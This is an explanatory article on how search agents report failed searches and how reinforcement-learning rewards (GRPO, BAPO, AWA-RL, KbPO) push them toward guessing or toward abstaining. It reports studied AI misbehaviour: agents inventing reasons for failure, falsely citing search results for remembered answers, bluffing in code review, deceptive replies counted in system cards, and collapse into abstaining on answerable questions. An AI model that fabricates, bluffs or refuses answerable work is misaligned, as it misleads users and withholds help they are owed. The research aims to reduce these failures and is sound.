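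The agent should say why a search failed only if it has evidence of the cause, such as an error status, because a false explanation can hide the fact that a tool is broken.

### "I did not find it" and "it does not exist"

The wording of the outcome should match the evidence:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "I did not find it." | A record of the search |
| "It is not in this source." | A complete reading of the source, or a working search that would have found the answer if it were there |
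| "It does not exist." | A reliable statement that there is none, a complete list without it, or a proof that the question rests on a mistake |

After a failed search, the agent can always say truthfully that it did not find the answer. To say that the answer isn't in the source, it needs to know how well its search covered the source. If it reads a ten-page contract from start to finish and finds no cancellation clause, it can report that there isn't one. With an index of 21 million passages, even many different failed queries justify only "probably not", and only if the search tool can find comparable facts known to be there. For a database, the agent also has to confirm that its filters are valid.

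Failed searches alone rarely show that something does not exist. An agent can say that tigers don't lay eggs if it has read in a source that they give birth to live cubs. But if its search for the river in Cheltenham returns only pages about cricket, it should say "I did not find it."

### Teaching a model to explain what is missing

A model that abstains can still give a poor explanation. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47.2% of the unanswerable questions, but it both abstained and gave the right explanation on only 2.3% of them. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to do both. In one of their examples, the task is to find *x*² + *y*, but the problem never defines *y*. A good reply says "I don't know" and points out that *y* is missing.

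The model first learned from worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then through reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, it received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation matched a reference. On an answerable question, it received 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Correct formatting added 1 to the reward.

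The table shows the results on the researchers' own test, in percent. The last column counts replies that both abstain and explain correctly.

| Version | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Explained correctly, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
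| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Without the initial worked examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Without the reward for explaining | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The worked examples improved the explanations most, and the reward for explaining added about five points. Putting five examples in the prompt produced much of the gain without any training, which makes it a reasonable first step for a builder. The penalty kept the model from abstaining too readily on questions it could have answered.

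The researchers did not test the model with search tools. Its explanations cover what is wrong with a question, but a report of a failed search also has to describe what the agent did. The reward would also need to change, because it gives a wrong guess 0 and an honest "I don't know" −1 when an answer exists but the agent's index lacks it.

### Rewriting a bad report

Take the earlier question about a composer from Gloucestershire who taught at a girls' school and wrote an opera based on the *Mahabharata*. The agent's three searches led it to Vaughan Williams instead of Holst. Suppose it had abstained with this reply:

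> "After extensive research, I can confirm that no composer meets all of these criteria. This information is not publicly available."

The first sentence claims that the composer doesn't exist, and the second invents a reason for not finding him. The user also can't tell that "extensive research" means three queries. Here is a better version:

> "I did not find a composer who meets all your conditions. The nearest match was Ralph Vaughan Williams, born in Gloucestershire in 1872. He is not the answer, because a full list of his operas includes none based on the *Mahabharata*. I also found no evidence that he taught at a girls' school. On 4 December 2026, I searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for composers born in Gloucestershire, for Vaughan Williams and girls' schools, and for his operas. I can't tell whether the right composer is missing from that copy or my queries missed him. A good next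 step would be to search for operas based on the *Mahabharata*."

The list of queries shows that the agent included Vaughan Williams's name every time it searched for the opera. The user can search elsewhere without his name, and may find Holst's *Savitri*. If the agent remembers Holst with enough confidence, it can add Holst's name to the answer and label it as unconfirmed.

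## Why rewarding only correct answers trains away reports of failure

A search agent rewarded only for correct answers gradually stops reporting failed searches. An abstention scores the same as a wrong guess, but some guesses are right. The usual training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question, so these lucky guesses make the agent more likely to guess and less likely to abstain.

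### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many open search agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. For each training question, it goes through four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts, often 8 or 16, each with its own searches and final reply.
2. A program or another model scores each reply, for example 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if not.
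3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps one group from changing the model too much.

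Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to name the river in Holst's birthplace, using a search index that has nothing about it. One attempt guesses correctly, by luck, that it is the Chelt. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

| Final reply | Attempts | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "River Chelt" | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
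| "River Severn" | 6 | 0 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |

Training makes the honest reply less likely, just as it does the wrong ones. If no attempt had guessed the Chelt, all the scores and advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Abstaining therefore becomes less likely whenever another attempt is right, and never becomes more likely.

Some outcome rewards can score abstention below a wrong answer. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores replies by their word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "River Chelt", the wrong answer "River Severn" would score 0.5 because one of its two words matches, while "I don't know" would score 0. Liu, Yin and colleagues also give −1 to any reply in the wrong format, so an agent that explains its failure outside the answer field scores lower than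 one that guesses inside it.

GRPO normally gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds Cheltenham and then admits it can't find the river, GRPO penalizes the successful first search along with the admission. To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues checked whether each penalized search had returned only documents that successful attempts at the same question had also found. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the penalized searches passed this check and were probably sound.

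One training method reduces the penalty for good searches in failed attempts and rebalances the positive and negative advantages of final answers. Its overlap score, averaged over seven question sets, was 56.7, compared with 49.2 for the standard method. But when every attempt at a question fails, there are no successful attempts to compare with, so the method can't protect a good search that ends in an honest report of failure.

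The shared advantage can also reinforce false statements. If an agent recalls the River Chelt from memory but writes "the search results identify the River Chelt", training strengthens that false sentence along with the correct answer. This may be one reason *Search-R1* so often described findings that were not in its results.

### Abstention before and after training

Liu, Yin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the *ReSearch* agent, which is the same model after GRPO training on correct answers. They told both to reply "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. On 80 multi-step questions, the abstention rate was 18.75% for the original model and 3.65% for the trained one. The paper's percentages imply these counts:

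| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

Part of this drop is justified, because a more capable agent should abstain less. But the original model abstained on 15 of the 47 questions it didn't answer correctly (32%), and the trained model on only 3 of 39 (8%). Training added eight right answers and four wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than twice the benefit of a right one.

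The sample is small, and *ReSearch* may have ignored an instruction that was not part of its usual prompt. *EchoSpec* provides stronger evidence because it measured abstention on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, so better searching can't justify fewer abstentions. In all three runs training Qwen2.5-7B with the *Search-R1* recipe, the model's abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

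The prompt still affects how often the agent abstains after training. The released *Search-R1* agent abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence when it used its own prompt. A prompt that permitted abstention raised this to 36.6%, but the agent then also abstained on 30.2% of the same questions with the evidence intact. When Chandradevan and colleagues also allowed it to answer "unknown", it still abstained less than 1% of the time, so the exact wording or setup probably makes a large difference.

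Once abstention is rare, it is hard to bring back with GRPO, which can only reinforce replies that the model still produces. If a model abstains in 18.75% of its attempts, about 81% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one abstention. If it abstains in 3.65%, only about 26% will. These figures assume that abstentions are spread evenly over the questions, but in practice they cluster on the hard ones, so many groups for easier questions would contain none.

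### Three simple remedies

The obvious remedies are to show the model examples of abstention, train it on some questions that have no answer, or give it a fixed reward for abstaining. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried all three on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as baselines for their own method, which adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how hard the question is for the model.

They ran the second and third remedies from two starting points. "From scratch" means that reinforcement learning began with the ordinary model. "Cold start" means that the model first learned from 5,000 successful search trajectories written by gpt-oss-120b. The prompt always allowed the reply "not enough information".

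The table shows outcomes per 100 test questions, calculated from the paper's averages. The questions come from three multi-step sets and all have answers, so abstaining helps only when it replaces a wrong answer.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, no refusals | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Demonstrations only, 10% refusals | 52.5 | 36.6 | 10.9 |
| Demonstrations only, 30% refusals | 50.5 | 38.8 | 10.7 |
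| From scratch, no unanswerable questions | 47.2 | 52.3 | 0.5 |
| From scratch, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5 | 17.3 | 52.2 |
| Cold start, no unanswerable questions | 54.4 | 45.4 | 0.2 |
| Cold start, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| From scratch, reward of 0.05 for abstaining | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Cold start, no reward for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Cold start, reward of 0.2 for abstaining | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
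| Cold start, reward of 0.6 for abstaining | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |

When 10% of the demonstrations were refusals, wrong answers fell by about ten percentage points and right answers by only half a point. That is a very good tradeoff, but raising the share of refusals to 30% didn't improve it. Abstention stayed between about 11% and 13%, and the model got slightly worse at answering. These models had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep abstaining once rewarded for correct answers.

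Adding unanswerable questions to training had opposite effects from the two starting points. When the model was trained from scratch with 30% unanswerable questions, it abstained on more than half of the test questions, although all of them had answers. If abstaining scores 1 on the unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains averages 0.30, while one that always answers, and is right on 47% of the answerable questions, averages 0.33. Early in training, when the model was right less often, always abstaining probably scored higher, which may explain the result.

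The cold-started model was more accurate, so it had less to gain from always abstaining. It had also learned from demonstrations that always ended in an answer. If it abstained in 0.2% of attempts, only about 3% of groups of 16 attempts would contain an abstention to reinforce. This would explain why training on the unanswerable questions barely changed its behavior.

After a cold start, a fixed reward for abstaining worked much better than the researchers' summary suggests. They describe a "zero-sum trade-off" because their combined score, RA-F1, hardly changed. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) per 100 questions rises from 11.6 without the reward to 21.5 with a reward of 0.2 and 29.7 with 0.6. At 0.6, the agent gives 11 fewer right answers and almost 30 fewer wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for many uses, though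 the test doesn't show whether the agent also abstains when the evidence is missing.

When the model was trained from scratch, however, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of the questions. A guess with more than a 5% chance of being right earns more on average, so the size of the reward alone can't explain why it abstained so often.

### How a reward of 0.05 could lead to constant abstention

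Dividing by the standard deviation is a possible explanation. If one of eight attempts abstains for a reward of 0.5 and the other seven are wrong and earn 0, the group's average reward is 0.0625 and its standard deviation is 0.165, so the abstention's advantage is (0.5 − 0.0625) / 0.165, or about 2.65. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the average and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, and the advantage is again 2.65. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.44 and 0.044.

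*EchoSpec* proves this for groups of any size. If *k* of *G* attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*), however small the difference in reward between abstaining and answering wrongly. One abstention among eight attempts has an advantage of √7, the same as the lucky guess in the table of Holst's river. When every other attempt is wrong, the algorithm therefore reinforces a lone abstention as strongly as it would a lone correct answer.

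In groups that contain a right answer, the abstention has a negative advantage, but often a small one. With one right guess, six wrong ones and an abstention worth 0.05, the abstention's advantage is −0.25. Averaged over all outcomes for the seven guesses, its advantage is positive if each guess has less than about a 24% chance of being right, whereas the reward of 0.05 was supposed to set that threshold at 5%.

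The threshold rises as the model abstains more often. With seven abstentions and one guess, the algorithm favors abstaining unless the guess has at least a 50% chance of being right. A model that starts abstaining on its hardest questions may therefore come to abstain on questions it could often answer.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also standardized the scores within each group, according to their paper's appendix, but their setup differed from this example. They used groups of 16, for which the threshold for a lone abstention is about 16%. They also doubled the standardized outcome score and combined it with two citation scores. An abstention without citations would lose points for failing to cover the evidence but avoid the penalty for irrelevant citations.

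It is unclear whether the model was weak enough for this to happen. In tests by Liu, Yin and colleagues, the untrained model with a search tool answered 21.5% of questions correctly on MuSiQue and 43% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two sets that supplied the training questions. Both averages are above 16%, but they may include many questions that the model had almost no chance of answering correctly. The model may also have done worse at first because it had to learn a new reply format.

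*EchoSpec* provides more direct evidence. Its reward gave 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and −0.1 for a wrong answer, so a model that maximized its average score would abstain only if its chance of being right was below 9%. With the division, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps. Subtracting the average without dividing avoided this collapse into abstention, and the penalty then controlled the abstention rate as intended.

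A fixed reward for abstaining doesn't always lead to constant abstention, even from scratch. In an experiment by Liu, Yin and colleagues, a reward of 0.5 made Qwen2.5-3B abstain on 53.1% of questions, far below the 99.9% in the other study. The result was still poor, with accuracy of 30.6%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO.

Filtering training questions, a common way to save computing time, may add to the problem. Zhang, Fan and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong in a trial run, because the model learns nothing from them under a correctness reward. If the reward also covers abstention, this filter discards the questions the model always got wrong, where abstaining is most clearly justified.

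### When honest replies survive training

Even without the division, a model can drift toward whichever reply gets more reward at the start of training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when a model keeps giving honest replies despite this pressure. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The model always gets a reward of 0.3 for replying "correct", even if the function has a bug, because tests can miss bugs. It gets a larger reward, *r*, for replying "buggy", but only if it also gives an input on which the function fails.

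On a buggy program, the honest reply earns an expected reward of *pr*, where *p* is the model's chance of finding such an input. In the simplest version of the theory, the model keeps replying honestly if *pr* is greater than the guaranteed reward *b*, which is 0.3 here. The table shows three runs of a three-billion-parameter model whose *p* started at 0.735. Before reinforcement learning, it called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

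| Reward *r* | Average payoff of trying, *pr* | Buggy programs called buggy after 100 steps (%) | Correct programs called correct after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.29 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.817 | 0.60 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.225 | 0.90 | 93 | 45 |

In the first run, the reward for trying was only slightly lower than the reward for bluffing, and the model stopped giving the honest reply. In the third run, the reward for finding bugs was so high that the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy. An update on either correct or buggy programs also changes the model's replies to the other kind, and the researchers found that this spillover was almost as strong as the direct effect.

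After a failed search, an agent can honestly report the failure for a fixed reward, or guess and risk earning nothing. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *b*, abstaining has the higher expected reward when *b* is greater than the guess's chance of being right. When only correct answers are rewarded, *b* is zero, so guessing is favored whenever the guess might be right, and training removes reports of failure. A positive *b* protects these reports, but it also rewards the agent for giving up on any question where its current chance of being right is below *b*.

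This could get worse if the agent can't yet tell a missing article from a badly worded query, because it will then carry its abstentions over from unanswerable questions to answerable ones. Such spillover fits the run in which including 30% unanswerable questions led the agent to abstain on 52.2% of questions that all had answers.

The "race" in the title is between the model getting better at the task and training pushing it away from trying. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov set the initial average reward for an honest attempt 5% below that for a bluff. Honest replies became rarer in all four runs, but the remaining attempts improved and eventually received more reward than bluffing. After 160 steps, the models were honest on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems. In four comparison runs, attempts received random rewards with the same initial average, so better attempts were not rewarded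 more, and honesty fell to 1% or less.

They also tested abstention on school math problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered. Under the earlier threshold formula, a penalty of 2.9 for a wrong answer made answering worthwhile only if the model had at least a 75% chance of being right. That threshold was above its initial accuracy, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, and it still answered 94% of the problems at the end.

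With a penalty of 9.4, the threshold was 90%. The model's accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it almost stopped answering. It ended up abstaining on at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

These results suggest that an agent should become good at searching before training makes abstention attractive. In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded honest attempts generously, then cut the reward once the model had improved. In the harder version, three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while three trained with the low reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered only partly. A cold start may similarly help search agents by raising their success rate before they can get any reward for abstaining.

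A model that has stopped giving honest replies may still distinguish the two kinds of problem internally. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the logic model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. In the models that later collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a random problem of one kind against a random problem of the other correctly 92% to 99% of the time. If search agents behave similarly, their reports of failure may be easier to restore than their replies suggest.

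None of these tasks involved a search tool, and the models had fewer than four billion parameters. Most of the thresholds come from one or two runs at each end. The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation and expect that including it would shift the thresholds.

### Training on tasks that cannot be done

A developer can reward honest reports of failure more safely on tasks it has made impossible, because it knows those reports are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this kind of training. Earlier OpenAI models had invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable, so the company disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. It also rewarded such admissions on impossible coding tasks and on requests from which it had removed something essential, such as an image.

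The card compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. In the first three rows, lower is better.

| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies with broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks | 47 | 17 |
| Deceptive replies about a missing image | 87 | 9 |
| Recall on *AbstentionBench* | 44 | 53 |

The improvement with broken tools is large, but the test closely resembles the training, and the two models differ in other ways. The gain on *AbstentionBench*, where the questions are unanswerable, is much smaller. This suggests that learning to report that a tool is broken only partly carries over to recognizing an unanswerable question, although the two tests use different measures. The card doesn't report how often the model gives up when its tools work.

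A model could learn to report every visible fault and still invent an answer after a silent failure. To cover those cases, a developer can add questions with deleted evidence to the training, paired with intact versions of the same questions.

The same card shows that a model can learn to abstain far more often with little loss of accuracy, at least when it has no web access. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, so it abstained on about 1%. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on about 52%. GPT-5's full-size reasoning model abstained on only about 5%. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the training caused the difference between the two small models.

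The rate of deception was lower in ordinary use, where an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive replies and that 81% of its flags were correct. The figures cover several kinds of deception, some of them minor, so they don't measure how often a failed search led to a made-up answer.

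OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reuses the tests for deceptive behavior from the GPT-5 card and adds tests for two behaviors found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

Measured rates of deception depend heavily on what counts as deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that a stricter definition lowered the measured rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. A developer comparing two models on impossible tasks should score both with the same definition and publish some of the replies so that readers can judge whether the definition is reasonable.

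## Rewards for abstaining that depend on how hard the question is

A fixed reward gives an agent as much for abstaining on an easy question as on a hopeless one, and it can lead the agent to abstain far too often. Newer training methods make the reward depend on how likely the agent is to answer correctly. The best of them remove many wrong answers but also lose a few right ones. Most of these rewards depend on how hard the agent finds a question, not on whether its search found any evidence.

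### BAPO: a bonus only when every attempt fails

Liu, Yin and colleagues built Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO) on GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. BAPO treats a question as beyond the model's ability if no attempt in the group is correct, and only then rewards "I don't know". It goes through these steps for each training question:

1. The model makes eight attempts, each with up to three searches.
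2. Each attempt scores between 0 and 1 for its overlap with the reference answer, or −1 if the reply is in the wrong format.
3. If no attempt scores above 0, each "I don't know" earns a bonus of 0.5, unless one of the two timing controls below withholds it.
4. Early in training, the bonus is available only while the model abstains in fewer than 5% of its attempts. This phase ends when the model's score on a validation set has leveled off for five steps.
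5. In the later phase, the bonus is available unless the eight attempts contain four or more different answers. If a group contains neither a right answer nor an abstention, the model makes up to 16 more attempts.
6. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the model.

The early control stops the model from collecting easy rewards for abstaining before it has learned to search. The 5% floor keeps abstention from disappearing during that time. The later control is based on the assumption that a model giving many different answers is still exploring and might find the right one.

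Suppose the question is about Cheltenham's river and the reference answer is "Chelt". Of the eight replies, five are "Severn", one is "Avon" and two are "I don't know". The table shows how BAPO would treat this group and two variations on it.

| Situation | Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of "I don't know" | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, when the model abstains in 12% of all attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
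| Early, when it abstains in 3% of all attempts | 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Late | 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Late, but the wrong answers include Severn, Avon, Thames and Wye | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, but one "Severn" is "Chelt" | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

In the last row, a single lucky guess makes training discourage the honest replies, as an ordinary outcome reward would. A wrong answer that overlaps with the reference, such as "River Severn" for "River Chelt", also blocks the bonus, so the example leaves out "River".

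The size of the bonus hardly matters, because BAPO gives it only in groups without a right answer, and *EchoSpec* proves that dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size in those groups. If only one of the eight attempts abstains, training reinforces abstaining on average when each of the other seven has less than about a 22% chance of being right. BAPO can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions that it would answer correctly one time in five.

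### What BAPO gained and what its parts contribute

Liu and colleagues compared BAPO with ordinary GRPO and with refusal fine-tuning. For refusal fine-tuning, they sampled eight replies to each question and trained the model to imitate the correct ones, or to reply "I don't know" if none was correct. All three methods started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same 5,000 questions.

The table gives accuracy and precision in percent. GRPO's two scores are equal because its agent never abstained.

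| Question set | GRPO, both scores | BAPO accuracy | BAPO precision | Refusal fine-tuning accuracy | Refusal fine-tuning precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 24.5 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 29.5 | 29.5 | 38.8 | 11.0 | 36.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 14.5 | 48.2 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 36.8 | 56.0 |

The four sets contain only 725 questions in total. The percentages imply that the GRPO agent got 370 right and 355 wrong, while the BAPO agent got 361 right and 260 wrong and abstained on 104. BAPO gave 95 fewer wrong answers and nine fewer right ones, which is a very good trade for almost any user. A separate check is needed to tell whether it abstained on the right questions.

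After refusal fine-tuning, the model answered only 146 questions correctly and abstained on about 450. The untrained model probably failed so many training questions that most of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. Allowing the untrained model to abstain worked better, with 277 right answers, 304 wrong ones and 144 abstentions.

Liu and colleagues also tried filtering an agent's answers by confidence instead of training it to abstain. When they discarded the 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers whose words the model had given the lowest probabilities, accuracy was 36.7% and precision was 45.8%. When they instead asked the model to review its own reasoning, it rejected 68.8% of its answers, and accuracy fell to 17.5%.

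To see what each part of BAPO contributes, they removed the parts in turn from a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows approximate outcomes per 100 questions, with GRPO for comparison.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.1 | 54.9 | 0.0 | −9.8 |
| BAPO with all parts | 44.8 | 38.4 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Without the control for differing attempts | 43.3 | 36.3 | 20.4 | 7.0 |
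| Without either timing control | 37.8 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6 | 16.3 | 53.1 | 14.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the timing controls are critical, because the full version has the highest reliability score (51.3, compared with 49.0 without the controls and 44.8 with the fixed bonus). But that score gives only a modest bonus for abstaining. The last column shows that the ranking reverses if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The fixed bonus beats full BAPO whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.64 times the good from a right one. However, the controls preserve right answers, which matters most to users who can easily spot an error.

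The 5% floor seems essential. Without it, the 3B agent early in training stopped abstaining and never started again, so it abstained on none of the test questions. The larger Qwen2.5-14B trained with the floor, and its abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps, then recovered to more than 25%.

The run without the floor also gives a rough idea of the noise in these results. An agent that never abstains can't earn the bonus, so this run should have performed much like ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy was 40.7% against GRPO's 45.1%. Differences of a point or two between versions, such as the effect of the control for differing attempts, could therefore be due to chance.

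### AWA-RL: a sliding reward for abstaining

BAPO gives either the full bonus for abstaining or none. Zhang, Fan and colleagues proposed Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), in which the reward for abstaining falls gradually as the question gets easier for the model. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns an amount that depends on *p*, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly.

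They estimate *p* once for each training question, before this stage of training, by running a version of the model that always answers. They raise any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is then

1 − *p*^*g*

where *g* is an exponent between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. A lower *g* makes the reward for abstaining smaller and so encourages the agent to answer. On average, answering earns *p*, so it pays better than abstaining when *p* is greater than 1 − *p*^*g*.

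| *g* | Reward for abstaining when *p* = 0.1 | When *p* = 0.3 | When *p* = 0.7 | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | *p* = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.16 | *p* = 0.382 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.07 | *p* = 0.245 |

The paper describes this balance differently, giving the expected reward for answering as *p*^*g*, although a right answer earns 1 and the agent answers correctly with probability *p*. By the paper's argument, an agent with *g* = 0.2 should answer whenever *p* is above about 0.03. No estimate of *p* is below 0.05, so that agent should never abstain, but it abstained on 19% of the test questions.

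AWA-RL also corrects the reward if the agent abstains too much or too little across a whole batch of questions. Let *B* be the base reward for a question, *m* the average base reward over the batch, and *a* the share of attempts in the batch that ended in abstention. The method treats *m* as the share that should have abstained. The reward becomes

- *B* − (1 + *B*)(*a* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) if the agent abstains more than expected, and
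- *B* + (1 − *B*)(*m* − *a*)/*m* if it abstains less than expected.

For a question with *p* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.2, *B* is 0.21. Suppose the question is in a batch where *m* is 0.3. If half of the attempts abstain, the reward for abstaining falls to −0.13, which is below the reward for a wrong answer. If only 15% abstain, it rises to 0.61. In practice, the method averages the excess over successive steps and rounds it, so one unusual batch doesn't change the reward much.

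This correction probably prevents the collapse into constant abstention that a fixed reward can cause, because abstaining every time would drive the reward down to −1. But if the search tool broke during a batch, many agents would rightly abstain, the share of abstentions would exceed *m*, and the method would score them below invented answers.

With *g* = 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B trained after a cold start had slightly lower accuracy than with the same training and no reward for abstaining (0.529 compared with 0.552), but higher precision (0.662 compared with 0.559). These figures are averages, and the results differ greatly between the three question sets, as shown here per 100 questions.

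| Question set | Right, no reward | Right, *g* = 0.2 | Wrong, no reward | Wrong, *g* = 0.2 | Abstained, *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2 | 39.5 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 13.7 |
| HotpotQA | 67.4 | 68.4 | 32.3 | 21.9 | 9.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 15.1 | 34.1 |

All of the lost accuracy comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent gave eight fewer right answers. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three sets, yet the agent abstained on it much less often than on 2WikiMultiHopQA and got almost half of its questions wrong. The reward is supposed to make the agent abstain more often on harder questions, but it clearly didn't do so across these sets.

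After the cold start, the sliding reward was only slightly better than a fixed one. With the sliding reward at *g* = 0.25, the agent gave 50.9 right and 26.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it gave 48.8 right and 27.3 wrong, and abstained about as often. At higher abstention rates, the number of right answers minus wrong answers was almost the same for both kinds of reward.

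The advantage was much clearer when training started from the ordinary model. A fixed reward of 0.05 had made that model abstain on nearly every question, but with AWA-RL and *g* = 0.2 it got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. Zhang and colleagues report no runs with only the base reward or only the batch correction, so it is unclear which of the two kept the model from abstaining on nearly everything.

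The exponent is at least easy to adjust. The abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 training steps, and after the cold start it rose steadily with *g*, from 12.5% at *g* = 0.125 to 38.3% at *g* = 1. Zhang and colleagues prefer 0.2 because it has the best RA-F1 score. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, 1 is the better choice, with 45.8 right answers and 15.9 wrong ones per 100 questions.

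### KbPO and KbSD: when to trust memory, search results or neither

BAPO and AWA-RL don't distinguish between a correct answer from the search results and one from memory. *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does. Knowledge Boundary Policy Optimization (KbPO) assesses the model's memory and its search results separately.

To test the memory, they ask the untrained model each question five times without a search tool and count its memory as reliable if at least three answers are right. During training, a language model rates the retrieved text as 0 if it is irrelevant, 0.5 if it contains part of the information needed to answer the question, and 1 if it contains all of it. Results rated 0.5 or higher count as useful. These two tests divide the questions into four groups, each with its own preferred strategy and reward.

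| | Useful search results | Search results not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable memory | Combine the two (+1.0) | Answer from memory (+0.2) |
| Unreliable memory | Rely on the results (+1.0) | Abstain (+0.5) |

The agent writes a summary after searching, and a language model decides from it which strategy the agent used. The agent loses 0.5 for ignoring useful results and 1 for answering when neither source is reliable. These penalties apply in addition to the usual reward for a right answer.

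KbPO is closer to what honest reporting of a failed search requires, because the strategy it treats as right depends partly on the retrieved text. But its cut-off for useful results is too low. A score of 0.5 is enough, even though the instructions to the judge define 0.5 as partial information that is "insufficient". If a search finds that Holst was born in Cheltenham but nothing about the river, KbPO can reward the agent for relying on those results and treat abstaining as the wrong strategy.

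Among the questions the model doesn't know, KbPO also prioritizes those on which the model's five answers differ widely. Training is therefore less likely to include questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, although users would find those confident errors hardest to detect.

Feng and colleagues define the failure rate as 100 minus the sum of the refusal rate and an overlap score for right answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method's failure rate averaged 57.99% over nine question sets, compared with 69.32% for *Search-R1*. With the 3B model, the rates were 64.32% and 72.22%.

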